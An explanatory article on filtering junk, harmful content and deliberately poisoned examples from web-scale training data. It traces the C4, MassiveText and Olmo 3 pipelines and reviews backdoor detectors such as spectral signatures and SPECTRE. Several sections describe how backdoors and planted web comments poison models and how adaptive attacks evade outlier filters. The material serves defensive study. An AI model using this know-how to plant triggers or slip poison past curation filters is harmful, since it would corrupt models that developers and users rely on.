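# Filtering poisoned and harmful examples from web-scale training data

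## From web crawl to training set, and what a filter decides

Data filtering is the automatic selection of the examples on which a machine learning model trains. Large language models acquire most of their general knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, from a corpus of trillions of words. Most of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Image models also learn from pictures and captions on the web. These collections are too large for people to review, so developers use programs that score each item and drop the ones that score badly.

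Developers want to keep three kinds of material out of training sets. Junk is low-quality or meaningless data that nobody placed to influence a model, such as error pages, keyword spam and broken text. Harmful content is objectionable or dangerous in itself, such as hate speech, pornography or instructions for a weapon. Poison is material that somebody planted or altered to change a model's behaviour, and doing this is called data poisoning. Developers built most current filters to remove junk, so how well a filter removes junk doesn't show how well it protects against harmful content or poison.

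### One page through the pipeline

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that releases a new snapshot every month. *CCNet* (2019), an early cleaning project, reports that each page comes in three forms: raw (WARC), plain text (WET) and metadata (WAT). *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month.

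A curation pipeline is the fixed sequence of steps that turns such a crawl into a training set. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes existing ones as largely alike at the core, so one of them gives a fair idea of the rest. The pipeline for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the number of documents left after most steps.

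Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML. An article on pruning roses, for example, is stored along with the site's menu and readers' comments. The Olmo developers run a program, Resiliparse, that strips the code and the menu and keeps the readable text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that comments mostly stay in when the same program is used. The extraction method affects the finished model. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark project for data curation, models trained on text from Resiliparse scored at least 2.5 points higher on a 22-task measure than models trained on Common Crawl's own plain text.

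The next step applies heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules that keep or drop a document based on surface features. One checks the page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Others drop documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, contain repeated text, or use stock spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each document's language, and only English documents continue. The rose article passes all these filters, but together they remove 84.6% of the crawl. Much of that loss is probably due to language rather than quality, since *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, reports that only about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl pass the English test used by its English-only predecessor, FineWeb.

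Deduplication removes copies in three passes. The first removes exact copies of documents. The second finds near-copies, such as the same article on another site under a different header, and keeps the most recently crawled version. The third cuts long passages that recur across the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

| Step completed in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion |
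| Heuristic filters and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Developers run the filtering steps in different orders. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies before applying a blocklist. Removing copies cuts the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the blocklist then removes only another 5.5%. The share a step removes depends a good deal on when it runs, so it is poor evidence of how strict the step is. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 crawl snapshots. Its developers removed near-copies only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed unchanged for years could enter the corpus many times.

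In the Olmo pipeline, one classifier assigns each remaining document to one of 24 topics and another gives it a quality score. The developers then divide each topic into twenty bands by score, and a document's band determines how often it appears in the final mixture. *Olmo 3* gives an example curve that drops the bottom 40% of the data and includes the top 5% seven times. Under that curve, a planted page that scored in the top band would go in seven times, while a middling article might go in once. With academic papers, code and other sources added, the mixture comes to about 5.9 trillion tokens.

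### Score and threshold

Albalak and colleagues split any selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. A plain filter gives document x a score s(x) and keeps x if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, and drops it otherwise. In a heuristic filter, s(x) may be just the word count. In a model-based filter, a trained model produces the score, for example an estimate of how likely the text is to be English. Deduplication fits the scheme less neatly because a document's score depends on the other documents.

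The model produces the score, but people choose the threshold t, and their choices vary. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a web corpus from NVIDIA, sets it at 0.3 for English. *CuraWeb* uses 0.5, and *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb uses 0.65.

A threshold can be a fixed score or a place in a ranking. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that favours educational text, uses a fixed score. *GneissWeb* reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. *DataComp-LM* instead ranked documents by score and kept the top 10%, after trials in which keeping 15% or 20% did worse on its main measure.

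A fixed cut and a percentile ranking can select the same documents from one pool and different ones from the next. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents score 3 or more. A cut at 3 and a cut at the top 10% then keep the same 100. If only 50 of the next 1,000 documents score that high, the fixed cut keeps 50, while the ranking still keeps 100, half of which score below 3. In a ranking, t is the score at the chosen percentile, so whether a document is kept depends on what else is in the pool. Ranking suits a developer who needs a set number of tokens, while the fixed cut is better for one who wants to guarantee a minimum score.

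### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of unwanted examples that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable examples that it wrongly removes. A stricter threshold raises both. Precision is the share of removed examples that were unwanted. It depends on both the filter and the base rate, which is the share of unwanted examples in the data before filtering. The base rate can be tiny for poisoned examples.

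A developer might have one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. That number was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in 2025 experiments that Graf and colleagues cite. The developer might also have a very good filter, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

- Poisoned documents removed: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- Clean documents removed: 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10,000,000
- Precision: 248 ÷ 10,000,248 ≈ 0.000025, or 0.0025%

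About one in 40,000 removed documents is poison. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in four million for poison to make up half of the removed documents. If the target were instead junk that makes up 60% of the pool, the same filter with the same error rates would remove 594 million junk documents and 4 million good ones, a precision above 99%.

A developer could easily accept losing ten million documents, since they are only 1% of the pool and the Olmo pipeline drops 96% of its pages before computing any quality scores. But low precision rules out inspecting the removed documents, because nobody will read ten million of them to find 248 poisoned ones. The developer therefore can't confirm that the filter caught an attack, or learn what the attack was. The filter also misses two or three poisoned documents. The example assumed 99% recall, but to measure recall on poison,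 a developer needs a sample of known poison that resembles whatever a real attacker would plant. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists data filtering among the possible defences in its guide to attacks on machine learning, but warns that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

### Why a filter for junk can miss the rest

Counting symbols and repeated lines helps catch junk because junk differs from ordinary text in form. Harmful content differs in subject, so these counts can miss a racist essay that is fluent, well organised and the right length, while a list of forbidden words may flag a court judgment. Poison need not differ in form or subject. It is poison because of who placed it and why, which the text doesn't show. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, some of the planted passages merely claimed that one car maker was better than its rival, which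 many drivers could have written in good faith.

Even filters with the same target disagree. *Nemotron-CC* found that standard heuristic rules threw out 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated high quality. There is therefore little reason to expect a filter designed to remove junk to also remove poison. Graf and colleagues point out that current quality filters score whole documents, so they keep or remove a comment along with the article above it, and that these filters "are not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". In their simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived curation, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters apparently removed most pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted comments.

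### Noise and manipulation

Random noise, such as a garbled page, is error that does not depend on the learner or the filter. Manipulation means examples chosen by someone who may know both. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but that even a tiny amount of adversarial data can cause targeted mistakes.

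The distinction also affects how much we can trust a measured recall. If a filter caught 95% of last year's junk, it will probably catch about as much of this year's, because spammers write for search engines and readers and have little reason to evade AI laboratories' filters. A poisoner may have a strong reason to evade them. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, from white-box (everything, including the model's weights) through gray-box to black-box (next to nothing). Graf and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot see the training data or the model but can run the filtering tools that developers have published. Against such an attacker, a recall figure measured on old examples is likely to be too high.

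Attackers also have different goals. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A false-belief attack makes the model repeat a chosen claim or preference when users ask about the subject. General degradation makes the model worse at many or all tasks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys older work on classifiers, which uses "backdoor" in the same sense but calls general degradation "indiscriminate" poisoning. NIST calls it "availability" poisoning. The closest equivalent to a false-belief attack in the classifier literature is "targeted" poisoning, which makes the model get a few chosen inputs wrong.

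### Two separate literatures

Poisoning research is older than web-scale training. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years and found that the vast majority of the literature dealt with supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. Many of the defences from that work are dataset-level detectors, which find poison by comparing many examples, whereas an ordinary filter checks each document alone. These detectors often compare examples that share a label, but the documents in a web crawl are unlabelled.

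People who cleaned web text judged a filter mainly by how well models trained on its output did on benchmarks. As late as 2024, Albalak and colleagues listed better model performance, data efficiency, more efficient selection, sound evaluation, and less bias and toxicity as common objectives of data selection, but did not list resistance to poisoning.

Research on the two subjects began to overlap around 2023. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a vast literature on poisoning assumed the attacker could modify the training set, with little explanation of how. They then showed, for ten popular web-scale datasets, that an outsider with a small budget could do so. But they did not track planted material through text extraction and quality filtering, nor, according to Graf and colleagues, did earlier work on poisoned pretraining data.

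## Finding poisoned examples in labelled datasets, 2017 to 2023

The first poison detectors for machine learning were designed to protect classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a few classes. Every training example had a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", and the datasets held only thousands or tens of thousands of examples, so a defender could train a model on them more than once. Most of the detectors below depend on both the labels and the small size of the datasets.

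### Removing points far from the centre

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analysed the simplest defence, deleting outliers before training. The defender averages the examples in each class to get a centroid. A "sphere" defence then drops every example more than a set distance from its class centroid. A "slab" defence measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids, because the classes differ in that direction. Both defences give each example a score and apply a threshold, as filters for web text do.

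Testing such a filter against known attacks leaves open the chance that somebody will invent a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and let θ be the settings of a model. For every θ,

worst-case loss ≲ (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point the filter lets through)

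Loss measures how badly a model fits an example. The second term is large only if the filter would accept an example that the model fits very badly. The researchers searched for the θ that minimized the right-hand side, and that minimum is the certified bound. The bound is approximate and assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data and that deleting outliers hardly changes the clean data. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The defender needs the clean data to compute the bound, so it can be used to assess a filter in advance but cannot guarantee that a deployed model is safe.

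"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) tested a combined sphere and slab filter on linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The sphere removes examples far from the centroid of their class, and the slab removes those too far from it along the line between the two centroids. At first the filter used the true centroids, which no real defender would know. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack tested pushed the error rate above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which say little about whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker can vary them a great deal without the filter removing the poisoned examples.

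The filter did much worse when it had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%, because the poison had moved the centroids and so changed which examples the filter kept. With 5% or less, the researchers could still certify both image datasets as safe. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by assuming that the defender sets the rule on a clean starting set that the attacker can't alter, but someone has to verify that the set is clean.

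### Why distance fails in many dimensions

Distance from the centre has another weakness when examples have many features. In data with 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a clean point's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1. The distance is therefore about √10,000 = 100, and nearly all clean points are between 98 and 102 units from the mean.

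Now suppose that 1% of the points are poison, all in the same direction and at the ordinary distance of 100. Together they move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. They also add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² ≈ 99 to the variance along their shared direction, which rises from 1 to about 100. The sphere defence does not use that variance. It may even be less likely to remove the poison than clean points, because the poison now lies 99 from the shifted mean, closer than most clean points.

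If the same 1% lie at distance 100 in random directions instead, their effects mostly cancel. In a set of one million points, these 10,000 points have a combined displacement of about 100 × √10,000 = 10,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the coordinated points. Dividing by one million gives a shift in the mean of about 0.01, which is a hundredth of the coordinated shift and a tenth of the sampling error for a million clean points. The variance in any given direction stays close to 1.

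A filter that scores each point by its distance treats coordinated poison like noise, even though the poison does considerable harm here and noise does little. Coordination is a property of the group, so a defender can find the shared direction by comparing the points with one another. The variance along that direction is a hundred times the variance along any other.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a detector. They worked with backdoors in image classifiers. For example, an attacker adds a small mark to some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird", which trains the network to classify any marked aeroplane as a bird.

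1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each example under one label, record its representation R(x), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from it.
3. Subtract the average representation and find v, the direction in which the results vary most. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives this direction.
4. Score each example by its squared extent along v, that is, s(x) = ((R(x) − average) · v)².
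5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary variation between pictures hid the mark. It worked on representations because the mark alone is enough to predict the label, so training strengthens the network's response to it. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the "cat" class, the largest singular value, which measures spread along the top direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Even among representations, plain distance was a poor way to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, because their ranges overlapped substantially.

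They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The detector removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen settings in their main results. It did worst on aeroplanes labelled as birds, where it missed 57 of 250. After retraining, the network still classified only 2.0% of marked aeroplanes as birds, compared with 74.2% before the removal and 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Evidently 57 images were too few to plant the backdoor, so a filter can succeed without catching every poisoned example if it leaves fewer than the attack needs.

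With an expected maximum of 250 poisoned images, the algorithm as written removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 93% of the 3,750 removed images are clean, so its precision is low. On CIFAR-10, removing them did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is guaranteed to work. If the variance of both groups is at most σ² in every direction and a fraction ε of the data is poison, then the top direction separates them whenever the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. In the example with 10,000 features, this threshold is 600, so a distance of only 24.5 between the averages is enough. The required distance grows as poison gets rarer. For 250 poisoned documents among one billion, it is about 4,900, or 49 times the distance of a typical clean point from the clean average. A detector might still find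 poison closer than this, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), published the same month, describes a detector that starts from the same kind of data. The network gives a real speed-limit sign and a marked stop sign the same label, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the network's activations, the values it computes internally. They took the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with one label, reduced them to ten dimensions, and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

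K-means always returns two groups, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide if one of them is suspect. Chen and colleagues compared three tests:

- *Size.* Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A group that holds only 10% or 15% of a class is suspicious.
- *Separation.* A "silhouette score" measures how well two groups fit the data. Most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more and clean ones 0.11 or less, but one poisoned class scored 0.09, the same as its clean version.
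- *Reclassification.* The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and then has that model classify the group. If it assigns more of the examples to some other class than to their given label, the group is probably poison. This test was the most reliable of the three, though it costs another round of training.

The clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly in a dataset of handwritten digits with 10% poison, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. The film reviews are an early case of this type of detector working on text. The attacker had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. A summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual words in negative reviews. That cluster contained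 479 reviews, few enough for a person to sample and confirm the attack.

All these datasets contained a lot of poison, and the marks were easy for a network to pick up. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the mark is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

### SPECTRE

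Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, measured where spectral signatures, a detector from 2018, stop working. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a one-pixel mark began to plant a backdoor at around 64 poisoned images, and with 125 the backdoor succeeded 63% of the time. The detector removed the poison reliably only at 512 or more poisoned images. Between 64 and 256, it was worse than no defence because it deleted clean images and left the poison in.

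Filtering along the direction of greatest variance can fail because that direction need not be the one that separates poisoned from clean data. Suppose clean data has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2% of the points are poisoned and displaced by 5 in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to only about 1.5, so the first direction still has the greatest variance. An attacker who uses two or three different marks can also spread the poison's signature over several directions, so that the top direction misses most of it.

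SPECTRE deals with this by whitening, which rescales the data so that clean points have the same variance in every direction. After whitening, the 1.5 in the example stands out against 1 everywhere else. The rescaling has to be based on the clean data alone. If the defender used an ordinary estimate from all the points, every direction would have a variance of exactly 1 and the signature would vanish. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a robust estimator, which estimates the mean and variances accurately even when a small fraction of the data is corrupt. The number of samples such an estimator needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class and each representation had 4,096 dimensions, so they first reduced the data to a much smaller number of dimensions, k. Too small a k can discard the direction that matters, and too large a k includes directions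 where even the clean data is irregular. Setting k to 60 could fail completely, so they wrote a separate procedure for choosing it.

The final step scores each whitened point h with a formula from earlier work on outliers:

score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the whitened data, which would be close to the identity matrix I if there were no poison. Q gives more weight to directions with excess variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally and the score is just squared distance, while at a very large α only the top direction counts. The researchers used α = 4. They counted the poisoned images left after removal for three versions of the score, all applied after whitening:

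| Attack | Poisoned images | Left, distance only | Left, α = 4 | Left, top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two marks | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three marks | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Distance alone did quite well against a single mark after whitening and compression had removed the problem of many dimensions. Neither distance nor top direction was best in all three rows, but the compromise matched or beat both in each. Like the 2018 detector, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how much poison to expect, which determines how many images it removes.

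### Attackers who plan for the filter

A detector's results depend on which attacks its designers tried. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five outlier filters against attackers who knew how the filters worked. The filters scored each point by

- its distance from the class centroid,
- its distance along the line between centroids,
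- how badly a model trained on all the data fitted it,
- how far it lay outside the few directions that describe most of the data, or
- its distance from its nearest neighbours.

The five filters stopped every older attack tested, but attacks designed with the filters in mind got past all of them. With 3% poisoned data, these new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier on the Enron e-mail dataset from 3% to 24%, and the error rate on IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%.

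Koh and colleagues concluded that anomaly detectors are well suited to bad points that arise independently, such as measurement errors, but that an attacker can coordinate poisoned points so that each one looks normal. Poisoned points can also be easy for the model to fit, so discarding high-loss examples does not solve the problem. Regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, could make the model more vulnerable even though it reduces the influence of any one example, because the model was then less able to fit the small poisoned fraction.

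These attackers had generous advantages because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were linear classifiers. They aimed to raise the overall error rate rather than plant a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how well spectral signatures would have worked on a neural network. It also tested only automatic filters, and a human reader might have noticed that some of the poisoned text was strange.

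### Voting instead of filtering

A different approach leaves the poison in the data and limits its effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training set into many separate parts, trained one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so one inserted example can affect only one classifier's vote.

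The guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, with 180 for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 140 by two. An attacker would need 70 poisoned examples to produce a tie, and fewer cannot change the answer. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it covers both backdoors and attacks without a trigger.

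The guarantees were much weaker on harder data. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions in a training set of 60,000. For CIFAR-10, the figure was nine insertions in 50,000. More parts allow a larger lead, but each classifier then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which shrinks the lead. A better voting scheme might not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible result if the paper's conjecture about the limits of any defence is correct and the classifiers learn from data as efficiently as possible.

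The method does not carry over to training one large language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, each of which might land in a different part of the training data, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Divided among 501 models, the 5.9 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mixture would give each about 12 billion, and the developer would have to run all 501 to answer a single question. Voting is also harder for language models than for classifiers, which choose from a short list of classes, because two language models seldom write the same paragraph. They could vote on one word at a time, but many words are often equally good, which splits the vote and leaves little or no lead to certify. And since the method never identifies the poisoned documents, a developer could not use it to remove them from a shared corpus.

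### Backdoor or ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, questioned whether backdoor detection was a well-defined task. Robust statistics starts from a known distribution, such as the normal distribution in the example above, and treats departures from it as suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, they argued, a backdoor trigger is just another feature associated with a label, as whiskers are with "cat".

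They supported this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures. The resulting dataset was plausible, since cats do occasionally wear hats in photographs, and every label was still correct. A network trained on it became more likely to classify an image as a cat if it contained a hat. In the second, they added a small picture of a tennis ball to other images, which was enough to make a network trained on unmodified data classify them as tennis balls. By most definitions the ball is a backdoor, although nobody planted it, so there is no principled basis for designing a detector to flag the hats but not the tennis balls.

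*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering, a method for detecting poisoned data, to backdoors found in networks that nobody had attacked. Image sets that included the trigger got silhouette scores similar to those of clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every defence relies on an assumption about the data or the attack, and fails where that assumption is false. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE work only if poison separates from clean data somewhere inside the network. Partition and vote works only if a model can learn well from features that appear in more examples than the attacker controls, but many useful features are rare.

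They assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and defined a feature's strength as the change in a model's output on examples with that feature when one more such example is added to the training set. If another feature were stronger, they reasoned, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to target the planted one first. For each experiment, they estimated strength by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores. They compared the result with earlier detectors and with inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison does not help a model classify clean data. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger in two of their eight settings, so higher is better. Poisoned examples have wrong labels in a dirty-label attack and correct labels in a clean-label attack.

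| Defence | Dirty-label, 1.5% poison | Clean-label, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 41.9% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 51.1% |
| SPECTRE | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 85.6% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Strongest feature | 85.1% | 84.8% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE had almost no effect in the first setting, though both had scored at or near perfect in their designers' tests. The network, the attacks and the amount of poison were different, and Khaddaj and colleagues had written their own version of spectral signatures, so the table doesn't refute the earlier results, but it does show that they were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The strongest-feature method also failed in one setting with 5% dirty-label poison. Half the dataset already held so much poison that adding more changed nothing, so the measured strength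 of the backdoor fell to roughly zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time, which was easier to work out because they knew which examples were poisoned.

The method also discards many clean images. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned and the method removed 10% of all images, at least 85% of the removed images were clean, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

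### Later use

Newer detectors have not entirely replaced the 2018 ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies spectral signatures for models trained on program code. Every attack it tested succeeded completely, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a version of the method for federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, still cite Tran and colleagues as an example of removing suspicious samples before training.

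These detectors find poisoned examples before the final model is trained, but the defender must first train another network on the poisoned data to get the representations. That takes little compute for 50,000 small photographs and a very large amount for trillions of tokens, unless a smaller model can provide the representations. To use these detectors on unlabelled pretraining text, the defender also needs a way to decide which documents to compare without relying on labels.

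## Rules for cleaning crawled text, 2019 to 2021

While security researchers were building detectors for small labelled datasets, language model developers were cleaning web crawls with heuristic filters, most of which count things on a page. Google's rules for the C4 corpus and DeepMind's rules for MassiveText shaped much of the work that followed. Both teams mainly wanted to remove junk, though Google's rules also included a crude test for offensive language.

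### C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, needed a large body of clean English for pretraining. Most of the plain text that Common Crawl supplies was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. They took the April 2019 snapshot and applied these rules:

- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
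- Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page that contains "lorem ipsum" (printers' placeholder text) or a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose.
- Drop any page that contains any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
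- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one occurrence.
- Drop any page that a language detector does not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

The punctuation rule does the most to separate prose from the other text on a page. Sentences end in punctuation, but menu items and button labels usually don't, so the rule can remove them from a good page and keep the prose. It also deletes headings, many list items and a lot of verse.

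These rules cut 6.1 terabytes of English text to 745 gigabytes. To test whether the filtering helped, Raffel and colleagues pretrained the same model on each version, using about 34 billion tokens both times so that the larger version's size gave it no advantage. The model trained on filtered text scored higher on all seven measures. The gap was 3.3 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and less than half a point on each of three translation tasks. They tested the rules only together, so the experiment doesn't show which ones helped.

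### MassiveText

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and its training corpus, MassiveText. The team filtered the web portion with simple limits, which they applied to whole pages without deleting individual lines. They had also considered a classifier trained to recognise pages like those in a "gold" set such as Wikipedia, but worried that it would erase certain dialects and writing styles. Another option was to rank pages by the probability an existing language model assigned them, but this would have taken a lot of computation and can favour repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

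| Property | Drop the page if |
|---|---|
| Length | under 50 or over 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Hash signs, or ellipses | more than 0.1 per word of either |
| Lines that start with a bullet | over 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | over 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | under 80% |
| Stop words | fewer than two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
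| Duplicate lines, or duplicate paragraphs | over 30% of them, or over 20% of characters |
| Most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | over 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
| All repeated phrases of 5 to 10 words | over 15% of characters for 5 words, falling by one point per extra word to 10% |

Stop words are the very common words that hold sentences together. Requiring two of them removes pages that look like English but contain no English sentences, such as lists of search keywords. The repetition limits cover text of several lengths because one page may repeat a long passage twice and another may repeat a short phrase many times. For example, if "buy cheap shoes" appears 15 times on a page of 1,000 characters, it takes up 22.5% of the page, which is over the 18% limit for a three-word phrase.

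DeepMind tested the rules by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples taken after each processing stage. The heuristic filters greatly improved the models' predictions on test text, and deduplication improved them further. On all three test sets, a model trained on the finished web corpus did better than one trained on C4.

The MassiveText team dropped pages that Google's SafeSearch flagged as adult but did not use a list of forbidden words. They otherwise kept offensive text, partly because some applications need a model that can recognise it.

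### One page under both sets of rules

Take an invented page from a site about keeping hens. After text extraction it has eight lines.

| Line | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raising Hens at Home | 4 |
| 2 | Breeds Feeding Housing Contact | 4 |
| 3 | It is hard to sex a chick on the day that it hatches. | 13 |
| 4 | Most keepers wait until the bird is six weeks old. | 10 |
| 5 | By then a young cockerel has a larger and redder comb. | 11 |
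| 6 | His legs are often thicker too. | 6 |
| 7 | If you are still unsure, wait for the first crow. | 10 |
| 8 | Share this page | 3 |

The C4 rules remove lines 1, 2 and 8 because they don't end in punctuation. That leaves five sentences, exactly the minimum, but C4 discards the whole page because "sex" is on its list of bad words. If the page's author had written "tell a hen from a cockerel" instead, C4 would have kept all five sentences.

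The same page passes every MassiveText rule. It has 61 words with a mean length of about four characters, every word contains a letter, and no line or two-word phrase repeats. It contains four of the eight stop words (*to*, *the*, *that* and *and*). If SafeSearch doesn't flag it, the page enters the corpus with its menu and "Share this page" button.

Small edits can change these results. Without line 6, the page would have only four sentences, too few for C4 regardless of their wording, but its 55 words would still be enough for MassiveText.

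### What the word list removed

Raffel and colleagues had published the scripts for building C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released three versions of the corpus with *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. One was built with every cleaning rule except the word list, which made it possible to see that rule's effect.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
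|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these figures, a removed document averaged about 1,400 tokens and a surviving one about 430. Long pages were probably removed more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word, and one occurrence was enough to remove a page.

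The list was an odd choice for cleaning training text, because its compilers wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where losing a harmless suggestion hardly matters. Raffel and colleagues used it to delete entire documents. They also built their model's vocabulary partly from the cleaned text, so the model processed "sex" as two pieces, "s" and "ex".

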